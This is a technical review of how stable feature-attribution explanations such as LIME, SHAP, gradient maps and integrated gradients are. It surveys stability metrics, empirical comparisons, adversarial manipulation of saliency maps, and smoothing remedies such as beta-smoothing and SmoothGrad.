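Rank correlations avoid the problem of scale. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses two of them for tabular data, Spearman correlation and Kendall's $\tau$. Kendall's $\tau$ is the difference between the number of feature pairs that the two attributions put in the same order and the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For the attributions (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2), Spearman correlation is 0.6 and Kendall's $\tau$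 is 0.33. The paper ranks features by absolute score, so a change of sign alone affects neither measure.

### Two explanations of the same input

Some explanation methods give different results even when the input doesn't change. LIME can do this because it draws new randomly altered copies of the input on every run. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on a single case from a breast cancer dataset, recording the five most important features each time. Only three features appeared consistently.

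In a test of input sensitivity, this noise can look like a response to the input. Suppose that two runs of LIME on one input typically differ by 0.05. If we compare the input with a neighbour 0.001 away, the noise alone produces a ratio of about 50. A search for the largest ratio will tend to pick such close neighbours and unusually noisy runs. Max-sensitivity doesn't divide by the distance, but the largest of many noisy differences still tends to grow with the number of neighbours. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe no correction for this, so their scores for LIME may overstate how much it responds to the input.

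*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) uses "stability" only for agreement between repeated runs on the same input, not for agreement between explanations of similar inputs. Larger random samples reduce disagreement between runs, though *S-LIME* notes that it is hard to know in advance how large they need to be. A simple safeguard is to explain the unchanged input several times before comparing it with similar inputs. Only differences larger than those between the repeated runs are evidence of sensitivity to the input.

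### Do the measures work?

According to *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), a reliable measure should barely react to minor noise but react strongly to a disruptive change, such as randomising one of its inputs. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) applies a similar pair of tests to max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity.

For the first test, they trained a decision tree on synthetic images. They explained each prediction by the pixels the tree checked, weighted by how well each check separated the training examples. Both measures gave a score of 0, meaning perfect stability, and the paper counts this as correct. But a correct explanation can change abruptly at a threshold, as the decision tree of Zhou and colleagues showed. A score of 0 is therefore right only if no sampled change sent an image down a path with a different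 explanation. That would be surprising for a tree with 64,337 nodes unless the changes were very small.

In the second test, random noise replaced the explanations, and the paper reports that neither measure identified the noise as unstable. This is puzzling because two independent lists of 784 standard Gaussian numbers are typically about 40 apart, so by definition both measures should be large. The failure may therefore come from how the explanations were generated or how the scores were interpreted. Part of the difficulty is that neither measure has a threshold above which an explanation counts as unstable.

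### A constant explanation scores perfectly

The main objection to all these measures is that a constant explanation gets the best possible score. If a method returns (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for every input, its local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity are all 0, and the rank correlation between its explanations for any two inputs is 1.

Yeh and colleagues pair max-sensitivity with infidelity, which is the average squared error when an attribution is used to predict how the model's output changes under a chosen set of input changes. A constant explanation will usually predict these changes badly, so a method that ignores the input is unlikely to do well on both measures. They accept a reduction in sensitivity only if infidelity doesn't rise.

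Requiring explanations to differ between inputs and to be similar for similar inputs wouldn't be enough, because an edge detector meets both requirements without using the model. It gives every photograph its own map, and it usually gives two nearly identical photographs nearly identical maps.

### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, extend the average to changes other than input noise. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) starts from the drift $\Delta$, which is the average distance $d$ between the original attribution and the attribution after a small random change $\tau$:

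$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[d\big(E(x), E(\tau(x))\big)\big], \qquad \mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}.$$

An ERI of 1 means no drift. ERI has five variants. ERI-S adds noise to the input, and ERI-T compares consecutive moments in a time series. ERI-R makes one feature a near-copy of another, as when a dataset lists temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. ERI-M compares successive versions of a model during training, and ERI-D compares average attributions before and after a small shift in the data.

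The last three test for problems that max-sensitivity can't detect. ERI-S is average-sensitivity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it has the same weaknesses. The ReLU at −0.099, with random neighbours within 0.1, has an average drift of only 0.005 and so an ERI-S of 0.995, despite the jump nearby. The scale of the attributions also still matters. A drift of 0.1 gives an ERI of 0.91, but multiplying the attributions by 100 raises the drift to 10 and lowers the ERI to 0.09. Sengupta and colleagues leave the choice of distance open, but report that the explanation methods ranked in nearly the same order under three distances, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.92.

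A constant explanation still gets a perfect score, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge. In one experiment, they trained a linear model on the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much of the variation in the outcome it could predict. The constant explanation had an ERI-T of 1, but its features predicted none of the variation, while the features chosen by gradient times input, which had an ERI-T of 0.21, predicted 87 per cent. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The experiment shows that reliability is not sufficient, but it is also evidence that reliability is not necessary, at least as ERI-T measures it, because the method with the most predictive features had the lowest ERI-T.

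Another problem is that random explanations score as more reliable on ERI-T than integrated gradients, a real explanation method. In Sengupta and colleagues' table, the random baseline drifts less over time than integrated gradients on all three datasets. On a dataset of brain recordings, its drift is 0.0042, compared with 0.0236 for integrated gradients. Sengupta and colleagues call the random baseline extremely unstable, which is true under input noise but doesn't match these drift results. The table may contain errors, since it also lists a drift of −0.2885 for SHAP, and an average of distances can't be negative.

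MCIR, which Sengupta and colleagues developed in earlier work, scores best. Its drift is exactly zero throughout, which they say is true by construction. They distinguish it from a constant explanation because its attributions depend on the input and the model. That is hard to reconcile with zero drift under input noise, because an attribution that depends on the input should change at least slightly when the input does.

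### Attribution separability

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure the noise between repeated runs and don't change the input at all. They run an explanation method 50 times on one input, which gives each feature a distribution of scores. For two features with distributions $p$ and $q$, they define the separation as

$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)}.$$

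The separation between two features' distributions is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top-ranked features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold. A user can then trust the order of the top $k$ features but not necessarily the order below them.

Conti and colleagues use a threshold of 0.9. If the scores follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread, then by their formula two features pass when their average scores are about 2.7 standard deviations apart, compared with about 0.9 at a threshold of 0.5. They confirm that lower thresholds produce higher values of $k$, and say that the right choice depends on the application.

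This approach deals with two of the earlier problems. It measures sampling noise directly, and multiplying all the attributions by the same number doesn't change the result, because the gaps and the spreads scale by the same factor. The constant-explanation objection still applies, however. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that a method whose scores settle on arbitrary but distinct constants is perfectly stable by their measure. For example, a method that returned (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) on every run would get the highest possible $k$.

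If a method has no randomness and its scores are all different, its separation is 1 for every pair of neighbouring features in its ranking. SHAP also had a separation of 1 for every such pair on two of the four datasets, where it used enough samples to be almost deterministic. A gradient is deterministic, so it can be perfectly $k$-stable even at an input right next to a jump. A low $k$ doesn't show that a method is bad, since two features may truly be almost equally important. Separability therefore complements tests that change the input but can't replace them.

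### Soft stability changes the explanation instead

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" for a different property. They keep the input fixed and test whether the model's prediction stays the same when they add features to the explanation. The explanation is a mask $\alpha$, a list of ones and zeros that marks which features to keep, such as the highest-scoring patches of an image. In their example, a model given only the patches that LIME selected from a photograph correctly identifies a loggerhead sea turtle. When they add three more patches, the prediction changes to coral reef.

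An explanation has hard stability at radius $r$ if no addition of up to $r$ features changes the prediction. Soft stability measures how often the prediction survives:

$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha'}\big[f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x \odot \alpha)\big],$$

where $\alpha'$ is a random mask that contains $\alpha$ and up to $r$ more features, $x \odot \alpha$ is the input with everything outside the mask set to zero, and $\cong$ means that the model makes the same prediction. Testing 738 random masks is enough to estimate $\tau_r$ to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, however many features the input has. Hard stability is more difficult to establish this way. If 59 random masks all preserve the prediction, we can be 95 per cent confident only that at most 5 per cent of all such masks would change it.

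Soft stability is independent of input sensitivity. A method could select the same patches in two nearly identical photographs of a turtle, and the model could still change its answer in both when three more patches appear. The measure also has a version of the constant-explanation problem, because a mask that keeps every feature leaves none to add and so always scores 1. The formula compares predictions only between masked inputs, so an explanation can score well even if the model misidentifies the turtle from the selected patches, as long as the model makes the same mistake when more patches are added.

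## Which methods fail when an input is changed slightly?

In early tests on images, every popular explanation method gave a markedly different map for some image that people could hardly tell from the original. The ranking of the methods depends on how researchers change the input. They can add random noise, which shows how an explanation behaves on average, or search for the nearby input that changes the explanation most. They can also pick a map in advance and look for an input that produces it.

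These tests can give very different results, even for a function that simply returns the larger of two numbers. At (1.15, 1.00) its gradient is (1, 0). If each number moves at random by up to 0.1, the second becomes larger than the first about 3 per cent of the time, and the gradient becomes (0, 1). The gradient therefore changes by 0.04 on average and by 1.41 in the worst case. An attacker could not produce the map (0.5, 0.5), because this function never has that gradient. A large network has far more possible gradients that an attacker could target.

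### Searching for the worst neighbour

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared seven methods in 2018: LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion. They let each input feature change by up to 0.1 and scored each method by its local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest ratio they could find between the change in the explanation and the change in the input.

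Of the seven methods, only LIME and SHAP were tested on tabular data, mostly on random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. In one example from a dataset of Boston house prices, two almost identical inputs received considerably different explanations. On artificial data with two features, both methods were stable when they explained a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied a lot between neighbouring inputs.

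The wider comparison used a network that recognises MNIST digits. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first added random noise to one digit. The probability of the predicted class barely changed, but the explanations did, dramatically so for LIME and occlusion. They then searched near each of 100 digits for the input that made the explanation least stable. All the methods were significantly affected, LIME most of all. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attributed LIME's result to its use of superpixels, patches of adjacent pixels that it keeps or removes as a unit. They concluded that perturbation methods are less stable than gradient-based ones.

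The shorter search for LIME and SHAP probably made LIME look better in this ranking than it should have, but differences in scale may have made it look worse. The paper mentions no rescaling of the attributions, so methods that produce larger numbers get larger ratios. Superpixels can increase the ratios further because every pixel in a patch takes on the patch's score. If the score of a 49-pixel patch rises by 0.1, the whole map moves by a distance of 0.7, compared with 0.1 if only a single pixel's score rises by that amount.

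The search was too slow to repeat on many large photographs, so it was run on only a few from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The published example is a picture of a bull mastiff. The altered picture looks the same, and the network's probability for the breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map changed markedly. So a gradient map can change while the prediction barely changes. We can't infer how often this happens, because this is a single image and the alteration was selected by a search.

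### How much of LIME's instability is its own noise?

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary for the same input. They ran LIME up to 100 times on one input and counted how often it picked each feature.

Zhang and colleagues first tested LIME on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. A decision tree divided the inputs into six regions, and in each region three of the eight features determined the label. They trained a random forest on this data and used LIME to identify the three most important features at one point per region. Different runs could pick different features. In several regions, LIME also mostly picked the features that the tree used to divide up the data and missed the ones that determined the label locally, an error that repeated runs wouldn't reveal. In one such region, LIME found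 the right features when they narrowed its sampling neighbourhood to a tenth of the width.

On real data, the amount of noise in LIME's explanations depended on the input. For a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into electronics and cryptography, LIME picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run on one post, but uninformative words on another. For a random forest trained to imitate the scores of COMPAS, a system that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, LIME picked the same five features across 50 runs, including race, age and the number of prior offences.

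LIME's noise can be substantial for one input and almost absent for another, even with the same model, so the share of noise in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's LIME scores probably varies between datasets. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (November 2026) still listed LIME's sensitivity to its own sampling as an established finding, and noted that SHAP is usually a random approximation too.

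### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, none of which involves random sampling. As a baseline, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255, in 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image network, classified correctly. For all three methods, on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

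That overlap is low, but well above chance. A 224 by 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, so two random sets of 1,000 would share about 20, or 2 per cent. According to an appendix to the paper, random noise didn't substantially change the overall shape of the maps, though it did change small pockets within them. Someone who wants to know which part of a scan mattered might therefore reach the same conclusion from both maps, but someone who relies on the exact pixels would not.

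The deliberate attacks did more damage. For an explanation method $E$ and an image $x$, they look for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(E(x),\,E(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and the same predicted class},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change and $D$ measures how far the explanation has moved in the direction that the attacker wants. The three attacks differ only in $D$. Suppose that a row of four pixels has the scores (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and that a change to the image turns them into (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3).

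| Attack | What it tries to increase | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, with $k=2$ | Minus the total score of the original top two pixels | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Mass-centre | Distance between the old and new centres of the scores | 0 | 0.7 |
| Targeted at the fourth pixel | Total score in the chosen region | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each attack takes 300 small steps. Each step changes every pixel by 0.5 in whichever direction would increase $D$, then undoes any change beyond the limit. The attack returns the most successful image that still gets the original label. The steps require the slope of the explanation itself, which is zero almost everywhere for the gradient of a ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore calculated the steps on a smoothed copy of the network and confirmed that the resulting images also worked on the original network.

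The top-k and mass-centre attacks both reduced the overlap and the rank correlation far more than random noise did. They were about equally effective by those two measures, but the mass-centre attack produced the more visible change. In the paper's example of the targeted attack, the network correctly labels a picture of a trailer truck before and after the attack, but the highlighted area moves from the truck to a cloud above it. None of the attacks changed a label or significantly changed the network's confidence.

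Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. Explanations of the smaller images generally changed less under attack. Ghorbani and colleagues think this is because an image with more pixels gives an attacker more places to make tiny changes that add up.

They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by scoring training examples instead of pixels. The influence of a training example $z_i$ on a test image $z$ is

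$$I(z_i, z) = -\nabla_\theta L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i),$$

where $L$ is the model's error, $\nabla_\theta L$ is the slope of that error with respect to the model's weights, and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the error averaged over the training set. The formula estimates how much the error on the test image would change if training gave more weight to $z_i$.

This test used a network that tells roses from sunflowers with 97.5 per cent accuracy, with only its last layer retrained, on 1,000 images. In a single step, the attack changed every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction lowered the influence of the three most influential training images. With a change of 8 per pixel, on average only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five, and the influences before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of about 10 per pixel lowered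 the rank correlation only to 0.8. In one case the network became more confident in correctly labelling an image as a sunflower, while the training images that supposedly explained the label changed from sunflowers and other yellow flowers to pink and red roses.

### Making the map match a chosen picture

Ghorbani and colleagues' targeted attack moves the highlighted area towards a chosen region, but the attacker doesn't control the rest of the map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, specified the entire map. They started from an image $x$ and a target map $t$, and used gradient descent to find an altered image $x'$ that makes this quantity small:

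$$\|E(x') - t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2 .$$

The first term measures how far the explanation is from the target. If the target for the row of four pixels is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), this term is 0.20 for the original scores and 0.02 for the altered ones. The second term penalises any change in the network's outputs $f$. If the network had one output and it fell from 0.90 to 0.80, the penalty would be $0.01\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ therefore keeps the outputs closer to their original values during the attack. This penalty is stricter than Ghorbani and colleagues' condition, which only required the predicted class to stay the same.

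"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" tests attacks on six methods, which are the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution. Pattern attribution multiplies a network's weights by patterns learned from data before sending the signal back. Each method was attacked 100 times on VGG-16, a large image network. Each attempt took two random ImageNet photographs and slightly altered one until its saliency map matched the other's. In one example, a photograph of a dog receives the map of a cat. The target doesn't have to be a real explanation. The paper opens with a map that spells out the words "this explanation was manipulated".

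The attack closely reproduced the target for all six methods. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals, no label changed, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was about 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues were about as successful with the gradient maps of three other networks.

Integrated gradients was one of the six methods that failed, although it was the hardest to attack in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments. These results are compatible, because even the most resistant method can fail. The attacks also had different limits, since Ghorbani and colleagues capped the change to each pixel, while the quantity above has no term for the size of the change. Dombrowski and colleagues measured afterwards how similar the two images were.

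Targeted failures are the most alarming for security, but they also require the most from the attacker, who needs the network's weights and hundreds of calculated steps. Scanner noise won't produce a chosen map by accident, so the results for random noise are more relevant to a hospital that trusts everyone who can alter its images. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that smoothing the explanations made them much harder to manipulate.

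### LIME against SHAP on tabular data

Later researchers have mostly confirmed that explanations can be unstable, but they disagree about which methods are least stable. They disagree most clearly about LIME and SHAP.

The older evidence favours SHAP. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME and SHAP on 20 tabular datasets, along with permutation importance, which scores a feature by how much the output changes when values from other examples replace its own. For a logistic regression, a simple model whose score is a weighted sum of the features, the average local Lipschitz estimate was 2.17 for LIME, 0.172 for SHAP and 0.191 for permutation importance. LIME was also the least stable on a second type of model. But the study used only three noisy copies of each input, and the noise was as large as the normal spread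 of each feature, which is too large to count as a slight change.

Conti and colleagues also found SHAP more stable than LIME when they ran each method 50 times on unchanged inputs and counted how many of the top features kept a reliable order. For random forests, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on every input they tested from two datasets, on 96 per cent of inputs from a third and on 74 per cent from a fourth.

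A larger benchmark from May 2026, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, found the opposite. It covers 32 datasets and three types of model, and changes inputs by between 0.01 and 0.05. LIME was generally the most stable method. For one group of accurate models, its average-sensitivity was 0.181, compared with 1.362 for Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to masked copies of the input. The third method, feature ablation (occlusion for tabular data), was often stable on average, but its explanations occasionally changed enormously, with a max-sensitivity of up to 72.6.

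The benchmark's settings may explain part of the reversal. It ran Kernel SHAP with 200 samples per explanation, while Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues used 5,000. The benchmark's datasets had 93 features on average, and one had 1,776. A linear fit with more unknown scores than samples has no unique solution, so much of Kernel SHAP's apparent sensitivity on datasets with many features could be sampling noise.

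LIME also had only 200 samples, but it gave little weight to samples more than about 0.1 from the input, and its regression pulls scores towards zero when the data contain little information. These settings could produce steady scores that have little to do with the model. LIME's low faithfulness is consistent with this possibility. The benchmark measures faithfulness on a scale from −1 to 1, with high values if changing the features with high scores changes the prediction most. Across the groups of models, LIME averaged between −0.08 and 0.28 on inputs that every model classified correctly, while Kernel SHAP averaged between 0.28 and 0.57. The paper suggests that LIME's neighbourhood may have been too narrow to capture how the model behaves.

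The benchmark's figures for LIME also look inconsistent. In the group of accurate models, its mean max-sensitivity is 0.172, slightly below its mean average-sensitivity of 0.181. The largest of several changes can't be smaller than their average, so the two figures can't have come from the same set of neighbours and the same calculation. This discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between LIME and Kernel SHAP, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences.

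In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work for the view that neither LIME nor SHAP is robust. They tested other methods on five tabular datasets, using a different explanation method for each of three model types, and measured the average Spearman correlation between an input's explanation and those of its neighbours. The explanations of nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by its most similar training examples, were the least stable on average. Because the model and the method changed together, we can't tell which was responsible.

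### Is integrated gradients still the steadiest?

Integrated gradients seemed the most robust of the methods that use a network's internals in the attacks on photographs, but this doesn't hold for all data. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) compared it with DeepLIFT and LRP on eight tabular datasets. They made 100 slightly altered copies of each input, discarded any for which the prediction changed, and averaged the rank correlations. On Adult, a dataset of census records, integrated gradients was the least stable of the three on average. They add that this result depends on the dataset and that integrated gradients isn't the least stable in general.

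Vascotto and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict Ghorbani and colleagues', because resistance to an attack on a photograph is a different property from steadiness under small random changes to a census record. But it does mean that we can't simply call integrated gradients "the stable method". The study can't test the rest of the old ranking, since it left out LIME, SHAP, the gradient and gradient times input because earlier work had already found them unstable.

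Results sometimes varied more between datasets than we might expect from differences between methods. Vascotto and colleagues combined the three methods into one ranking of the features and counted how many inputs had an average correlation of at least 0.8. About 85 per cent of inputs reached this level on a dataset about ocean regions, but about 1 per cent did on one about mushrooms, even though the network classified every mushroom in its training data correctly. A likely reason is that all 21 mushroom features, such as odour, are categorical, so even the smallest change replaces one category with another.

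The choice of neighbours also mattered. Explanations looked less stable when Vascotto and colleagues added random noise to each input than when they moved it slightly towards a typical example of similar data. Random noise can create combinations of values that never occur in practice, and the network may behave erratically on them. *Rethinking Robustness* similarly objects that existing measures react to random input changes that don't reflect the quality of the explanation method.

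Stability also varies between inputs to the same model. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) calculated the local Lipschitz estimate for SHAP and compared it with how ambiguous each input was. Explanations changed more for inputs in regions where the classes overlap than in regions where the data separate them clearly. A method that looks stable on easy cases may therefore be less stable on the borderline cases that people most want explained.

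### Transformers and language models

The original experiments used older image networks, but most of today's leading models are transformers. These split an input into pieces, such as words or image patches, and use attention weights to set how much each piece draws on the others. Some explanation methods derive attributions from these weights. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that deliberate attacks also work on these attributions, but that research on defences has concentrated on gradient-based ones. In its experiments on ViT-B/16, an image transformer, a different attention formula made the attributions harder to attack. Attributions are therefore fragile in at least some transformers too, but these results don't show whether the methods would rank in the same order as on the older networks.

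In the available results for language models, the kind of change made to the input matters most. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) measures the flip rate, the share of texts whose explanation flips after an edit. It compares encoders, which read a whole text at once and are common in classifiers, with decoders, the type of model behind most chatbots.

| Edit | Encoders | Decoders |
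|---|---|---|
| Delete words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffle words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Replace words with synonyms, or translate the text into another language and back | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |

The high figures at the top of the table aren't clear failures, because a correct explanation has to change if an edit deletes the word that mattered most. Synonyms and back-translation most directly test whether similar inputs receive similar explanations, and both types of model flipped in only 2 to 3 per cent of those cases. These are averages over non-adversarial edits, so they don't show that the explanations would stay stable under attack.

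Larger decoders had steadier explanations. The flip rate averaged 0.149 for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 0.083 for one with 70 billion. Decoders also did better than encoders, but the reason is less clear because the comparison doesn't separate model type from size, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses a test closer to those on images. It adds small random noise to the numbers that represent each word inside the language model Phi-3 medium and measures how much each word's score varies. Scores from HETA, the method the paper introduces, varied least. An independent comparison would be stronger evidence, and this one is fair only if every method's scores are on the same scale.

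The last column of this table marks the two points on which the studies disagree.

| Method | Kind of change | Result | Study | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven methods | Worst case found by search, MNIST | All changed significantly, LIME most | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | LIME least stable |
| Gradient | Worst case found by search, one ImageNet photograph | Map changed markedly; probability went from 0.7308 to 0.7307 | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | |
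| LIME | None; up to 100 repeated runs | Top features varied for some inputs and not for others | Zhang and colleagues | |
| LIME and SHAP | None; 50 repeated runs | SHAP's ranking generally more reliable | Conti and colleagues | SHAP steadier than LIME |
| LIME and SHAP | Large random noise, 20 tabular datasets | Ratio of 2.17 for LIME and 0.172 for SHAP | Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues | SHAP steadier than LIME |
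| LIME and Kernel SHAP | Small random changes, 32 tabular datasets | 0.181 for LIME and 1.362 for Kernel SHAP in one group | *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* | LIME steadier than SHAP |
| A different method for each of three types of model | Small realistic changes, five tabular datasets | Explanations of nearest-neighbour classifiers least stable on average | Vascotto and colleagues (2025) | |
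| Gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | Random noise of 8 per pixel, ImageNet | Under 30 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels remained | Ghorbani and colleagues | |
| Gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | Deliberate attack, ImageNet | More damage than random noise; integrated gradients resisted best | Ghorbani and colleagues | Integrated gradients most robust |
| DeepLIFT, LRP and integrated gradients | Small realistic changes, Adult | Integrated gradients lowest on average | Vascotto and colleagues (2024) | Integrated gradients least robust |
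| Influence functions | Deliberate attack of 8 per pixel, flowers | Two of the top five training images remained | Ghorbani and colleagues | |
| Six methods | Attack aimed at a complete map, ImageNet | All six closely matched the target; outputs moved by about 0.001 | Dombrowski and colleagues | |
| Explanations of language models | Synonyms or back-translation | 2 to 3 per cent flipped | *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* | |

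## Why do explanations jump, and does smoothing them help?

A gradient map can jump because the gradient is itself a function of the input, and in a trained network it can change much faster than the output. For a model $S$ and a small change $\delta$ to the input,

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where $\nabla S$ is the gradient attribution and $H$, called the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. The entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which feature $i$'s slope changes as feature $j$ increases. For $S = x_1x_2$, the gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, so raising the first input by 0.1 leaves the first score unchanged and raises the second by 0.1. In a linear model, $H$ is zero and the gradient never changes.

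A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units stay switched on, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere. Its gradient changes only at the boundaries where a unit switches on or off. The formula therefore describes a smoothed copy of the network, like the one Ghorbani and colleagues used to calculate their attacks.

### Why small changes to many pixels add up

Ghorbani and colleagues analyse the simplest model that an attacker could exploit, a single unit $S = g(w\cdot x)$ with weights $w$ and a curved function $g$. Its gradient is $g'(w\cdot x)\,w$. A small change $\delta$ alters every feature's score by the same proportion,

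$$\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\;(w\cdot\delta).$$

An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ can increase $w\cdot\delta$ the most by raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, each by $\epsilon$. Then $w\cdot\delta$ is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For $d$ weights of equal size whose squares add up to 1, that sum is $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and 388 for the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour photograph. If each pixel instead moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel, and $w\cdot\delta$ is typically about $\epsilon$ however many pixels there are. This helps explain why deliberate attacks did so much more damage than random noise.

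The comparison between image sizes is less reliable because it assumes that $g'$ and $g''$ don't depend on the number of pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues justify this by saying that inputs generally have a fixed overall length. But if a photograph has the same overall length as a digit, its individual pixel values must be much smaller, so a change of $\epsilon$ is larger relative to each of them. Part of the growth from 28 to 388 would then come from the assumption.

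The one-unit model also can't explain how the highlighted area moves from a truck to a cloud. Every score changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays fixed. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each attribution by its total, which would cancel the change completely. For the pattern to change, the model needs at least two units with different weights. The gradient of $g(a\cdot x) + g(b\cdot x)$, for example, is

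$$g'(a\cdot x)\,a + g'(b\cdot x)\,b,$$

a mixture of the patterns $a$ and $b$. If a small change to the input moves the two multipliers from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the map changes from mostly $a$ to mostly $b$.

A deeper network also lets an attacker change the explanation without changing the prediction. In the one-unit model, the same change to the input has the largest effect on both. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the input direction that most changes the explanation with the one that most changes the prediction, and report that the two can be at right angles.

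### Sharply curved contours

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the same problem geometrically. Inputs with the same output are like points on a contour line on a hillside. The gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour. An attack that changes the saliency map but not the output moves the input a short way along the contour, to a point where uphill is a very different direction. This can happen only if the contour bends sharply.

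For $f = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the contours are circles. Moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 1 turns the gradient by about 6 degrees, while the same distance along a circle of radius 0.05 turns it by about 115 degrees.

Their theorem covers networks built from softplus units, which are smooth versions of ReLUs:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

A larger $\beta$ gives a sharper bend and a closer match to the ReLU. If $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the same contour,

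$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\, d(p,p_0),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby, $d$ is the distance along the contour, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem also requires that the gradient's length stay above some positive minimum. Two inputs can be close together in a straight line but far apart along a winding contour, which is another way for similar inputs to receive different maps.

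The theorem only sets an upper limit on how much a map can change. This limit goes to infinity as $\beta$ grows, which is consistent with the kinks in a ReLU network's contours but doesn't prove that any particular network has unstable maps. Reducing $\beta$ lowers the limit but may not make every map steadier, because the actual change may already be far below the limit. Experiments are needed to show whether a network's maps are unstable and whether reducing $\beta$ makes them steadier.

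### Two ways to smooth an explanation

The theorem suggests a simple remedy, which Dombrowski and colleagues call $\beta$-smoothing. They keep the original network for predictions but replace its ReLUs with softplus units when they calculate the explanation. They found that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well.

SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of many noisy copies of the input, has a similar effect. For a single ReLU, the average gradient is the probability that the noisy input is above zero. This probability rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the input increases, and its steepest slope is about $0.4/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The gradient of a softplus unit also rises from 0 to 1, with a steepest slope of $\beta/4$.

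| Explanation of one unit | At −0.1 | At 0.1 | Largest ratio of change anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU gradient | 0 | 1 | no limit |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.5 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.16 | 0.84 | 4 |
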